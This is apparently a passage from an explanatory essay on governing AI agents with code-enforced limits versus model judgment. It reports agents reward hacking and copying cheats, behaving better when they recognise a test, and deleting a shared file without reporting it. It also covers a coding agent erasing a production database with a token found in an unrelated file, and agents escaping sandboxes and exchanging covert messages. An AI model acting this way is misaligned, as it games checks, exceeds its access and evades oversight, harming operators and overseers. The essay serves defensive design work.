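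Both companies keep some fixed limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. OpenAI wrote earlier that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own. Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules for high-stakes cases. It asks Claude to put human oversight first for now, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

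The change at OpenAI may also be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases, where judgment should help most. OpenAI also accepts that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

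The argument for judgment is strong for situations that no rule covers, but weak for rules that code can already check. A model that obeyed the refund limit 99.9% of the time would still break it about five times in 5,000 attempts, and comparing two numbers in code takes almost no computation. The retailer can also combine the two by having code refuse the late refund but let the model ask a member of staff for an exception and explain the fire risk.

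### The case for fixed limits

Microsoft puts more weight on limits. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a September 2026 draft covering the company's own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027.

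Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the company's code of conduct for its AI as a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Like the OpenAI and Anthropic documents, it describes how a model should behave but doesn't put a check between the model and a payment. A model that fails a task rather than bypass a rule makes an enforcement point harder to defeat, but the system still needs that enforcement point.

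The case for code depends on scale:

```
expected harm = actions × share that break a rule × average harm of each
```

If a new model breaks rules half as often per action but takes ten times as many actions, violations rise fivefold. The harm from each violation can grow too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned, according to The Decoder, that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may be harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

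The formula treats violations by different agents as independent, but agents can copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

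Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that runs many agents therefore has a reason to keep blocked attempts out of any record the agents share. However, Vaid tested whether agents gamed a visible check, not whether they could get past an enforced limit on payments or data.

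### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The 20 models varied enormously:

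| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. Code that checked who was using the file could have stopped this.

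Small differences in the table mean little. Each variant ran five times, which suggests about 125 runs per model, so 0.8% would be a single run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

These results give both sides of the argument some support. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so better models may need less policing. But a company that switched to a cheaper supplier could go from a model that almost never cheats to one that cheats in most runs, while a refund limit in code would work the same way with either model.

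A good score on cheating doesn't guarantee a good score on other risks. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the tracker, also gives results for prompt injection. In a test with 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best results, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Whether the scores carry over to real work

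Test scores may also overstate the reliability of a model that can recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test could understate the rate in ordinary use.

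AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reviews each run for cheating but may miss some cases, so AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These failures matter to the argument for judgment because the retailer would want a model to recognise that a rule doesn't fit the dangerous kettle, but a model with that ability can also justify breaking a rule that should apply.

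### Many routes to the same result

The refund tool in the kettle example is easy to guard because it has only a few fields. An agent that can operate a browser or write programs could give a customer $500 in several other ways:

| Route | Does the refund tool's check stop it? | Where code could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the refund tool | Yes | At the tool |
| Use the website where staff issue refunds | No, the check never runs | On the website's server, if the agent has its own restricted login |
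| Write a script that contacts the payment company | No, the check never runs | At the payment company, through limits on the access key |
| Raise the price in the order record, then request a refund | No, the check uses the false price | At the database, by denying the agent permission to change prices |
| Email a colleague and ask for the payment | No, the check never runs | In the payment rules for staff |

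Adding tools makes this list longer, and an agent that writes its own programs can create routes that nobody listed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open action space. Older security policies usually cover a fixed set of operations, such as the requests a phone app can make to the phone's operating system.

The same paper describes a second difficulty, the semantic gap between a policy and the place where code can enforce it. The refund tool's check receives an order and an amount, but a check on a browser may receive only a click at some position on a page. Conventional computers reduce this problem with several layers, each with its own checks. The operating system controls which files a browser can change, while the browser controls which websites receive its cookies, which the operating system lacks the information to decide. An agent turns a general instruction directly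 into clicks and commands, with no such layers in between.

A check should therefore sit where all routes meet and the facts needed to apply the rule are still available. For payments, this is often the payment account, since all five routes have to end there and the account has the amount and the recipient. Some rules, such as "Don't embarrass the company", have no such place because they apply to anything the agent writes, anywhere.

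### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Jer Crane, the company's founder, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

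The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deletion. One request took nine seconds to erase the database and the backups stored with it.

Railway's software confirmed that the token was genuine, but nothing checked whether this agent was allowed to delete this database. A token limited to web addresses would have stopped the request, as would a confirmation step that the agent could not complete alone. Backups under separate credentials would have greatly reduced the loss. Railway later recovered the data and changed that route to delay deletions.

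How often such incidents happen is unclear. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public reports of misbehaving agents and lists 3,607 incidents, of which 622 involved destructive actions and 121 were rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. They show that destructive actions aren't confined to one company, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because there is no count of the times agents worked without trouble.

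### When agents escape a sandbox

A case that came to light in July 2026 is more worrying for anyone who relies on enforcement in code. OpenAI had switched off some of its models' own safeguards and was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks inside sandboxes, isolated environments that are supposed to limit what software can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how the agents got around the network restrictions by using a shared service for downloading software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, all without direction from an outside attacker.

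The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but the package service could make requests on an agent's behalf. Agents could also write to the service, and they used it to pass messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the protections were incomplete and that containment remains possible. That is a fair reading of this case, since the unguarded route was an ordinary design flaw. But almost any escape can be described afterwards as a design flaw, so the explanation doesn't show that the next sandbox will hold. In practice, containment depends on whether a company can find the open routes before its agents do. A company is more likely to manage this for a small payment service than for a research cluster with many shared systems. Anderson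 wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely for the same reason.

### Permissions, budgets and actions that can be undone

A company can limit what an agent is able to do without predicting how it will try. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that permissions should shrink each time one agent passes work to another:

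```
what the worker may do = what the manager may do
                         AND what the planning agent may do
                         AND what the worker was given
```

Suppose a manager may refund up to $1,000, a planning agent up to $200, and a worker agent up to $50 on order 48213 only. A hostile email that takes over the worker can then cost the retailer at most $50. Many existing systems check only the most recent caller and lose track of who delegated the work.

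In Tallam's design, code can allow or block an action, but it can also pause it, narrow it, change its details, delay it, send it to a person, or undo it afterwards. Tallam's test program made each decision in a few millionths of a second, but nobody has yet tested the full design with working agents.

Even one fixed rule can greatly reduce cheating. Dang, a security researcher at Cogent, told five leading models to cheat and reports in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* that a single policy applied to their tool calls cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. About a fifth still succeeded, so one policy was not enough to stop agents trying to get around it.

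A budget limits the total loss. If the retailer's payment account sends out no more than $2,000 in refunds a day, the agents can't lose more than that a day through refunds, however many agents there are and whatever scripts they write. But a retailer that uses agents for twenty times as many refunds will need a much larger budget and will have more to lose. Budgets also do little to protect secrets, because a single message can leak a whole customer list.

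Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that nobody foresaw. The retailer could hold refunds for an hour before sending them, or keep deleted records for 30 days. Customers would then wait longer for refunds, and storage would cost more. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted records, or it could remove the protection through the same kind of mistake. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

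### Plans written as programs

Another approach is to make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this with two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The second extracts information from documents and emails but can't use tools.

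Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the report he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract(notes, "Bob's email address")
name    = extract(notes, "the report Bob asked for")
report  = read_file(name)
send_email(to = address, attach = report)
```

A hidden instruction in the notes to delete every file would have no effect, because the program is already written and contains no deletion. The notes could still contain a false address, so CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before the program sends the report, a policy can require that the recipient already has permission to read it.

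CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That 7-point loss is much smaller than the 21- and 50-point losses under FORGE's two sets of rules on the same benchmark, though the experiments used different models and baselines.

The plan is also much easier to check than an open-ended agent, because its five lines list every tool the agent will use, and either reviewers or code can check them. But the approach suits tasks whose steps are known at the start. If a user asks an agent to find out why a website is down and repair it, each step depends on the result of the last. Companies want capable agents for such work, so plan checking may cover a shrinking share of what agents do.

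It also does not remove every error. If the notes mention two reports, the second model may pick the wrong one, and checking Bob's permissions would not catch the mistake if he is allowed to read both.

### Rules that a model drafts for each task

Fixed rules tend to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. An agent that books a trip needs different permissions from one that answers a complaint, and the permissions an agent needs can change during a task. A model could draft a narrow policy for each task, since no person has time to write thousands of them.

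*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that the enforcement would depend on a model's guess. Nobody could prove that the model allows the right things, because there would be no exact statement of what it should allow. An attacker might also influence the draft. The problems of translating a policy into code also apply, and there is less time to check the result.

The same paper points to a property that makes model-drafted rules safer. If enforcement works correctly, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows something that was previously forbidden. A company can therefore keep its own limits and let the model only add restrictions:

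```
permitted = company limits AND drafted rules
```

If the model drafts a bad rule for a refund task, the agent might be unable to refund a kettle that qualifies, but it still couldn't refund more than $200 without approval. The arrangement works only if the company's limits are tight enough to be acceptable on their own, because the drafted rules might add no protection.

### What stays hard when proofs are cheap

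Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can vet every script an agent might write. An agent could instead attach a proof to each script, and the gate would refuse any script without a valid proof. Necula (1997) proposed this arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code*, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If an agent writes a script to refund everyone who bought the dangerous kettle, the proof could show that the script never pays anyone more than the recorded price, whatever orders it finds.

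Writing such proofs used to take experts a lot of time. AI is greatly reducing that time and can now produce very large machine-checked proofs.

However long a proof is, people need to read only the statement it proves and the definitions that statement uses, and trust the program that checks the rest. For a refund script, the company itself has to write that statement. The proof can hold for a reading that the policy's writers didn't intend, as with Ryanair's sentence about delays. The statement may also leave something out, so a script proven never to overpay could still send the customer list to a stranger, or refund the wrong orders because a model misjudged which ones contained the dangerous kettle.

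*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the meaning of a word such as "sensitive" depends on context and that policies change during an agent's task, so somebody has to keep the definitions up to date.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help people write better statements. Before approving a rule, the retailer could ask whether any customer could get back more than they paid, or whether anyone could qualify on day 45. Software would return either a proof that the outcome is impossible or an example of how it could happen. The examples would show staff the consequences of a rule they had misread, which is more useful than another proof that the code follows the rule. Staff would still have to think of the questions and decide whether each answer is what the company wants.

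### Fifty cases a day

Cases that code can't settle go to people, whose time does not grow with the number of agents. If the retailer's agents take 5,000 actions a day and code escalates 1% of them, people have to decide 50 cases a day. At 100,000 actions a day, they have to decide 1,000.

The approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of what those reviews would achieve. With the most helpful screen, people took a median of 33 seconds and approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. Suppose that 0.2% of the agents' actions are unsafe and that code escalates 80% of those:

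| | 5,000 actions a day | 100,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for people | 50 | 1,000 |
| Review time at 33 seconds each | 28 minutes | 9 hours 10 minutes |
| Unsafe actions | 10 | 200 |
| Unsafe actions that code doesn't escalate | 2 | 40 |
| Unsafe actions that people approve | About 2 | About 39 |
| Unsafe actions that go ahead | About 4 | About 79 |

The last column assumes that people judge the thousandth case as carefully as the first, which is unlikely because approval rates rise with repetition. A real case may also take far longer than half a minute, since the reviewer might have to open the order, read the conversation and call the customer. At ten minutes each, 50 cases would take more than eight hours.

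If the retailer raised the bar for escalation so that people still reviewed only 50 of 100,000 actions, or 0.05%, at least 150 of the 200 unsafe actions would go ahead without review. It would do better to save those 50 reviews for actions it can't undo, and have code cap or delay the rest.
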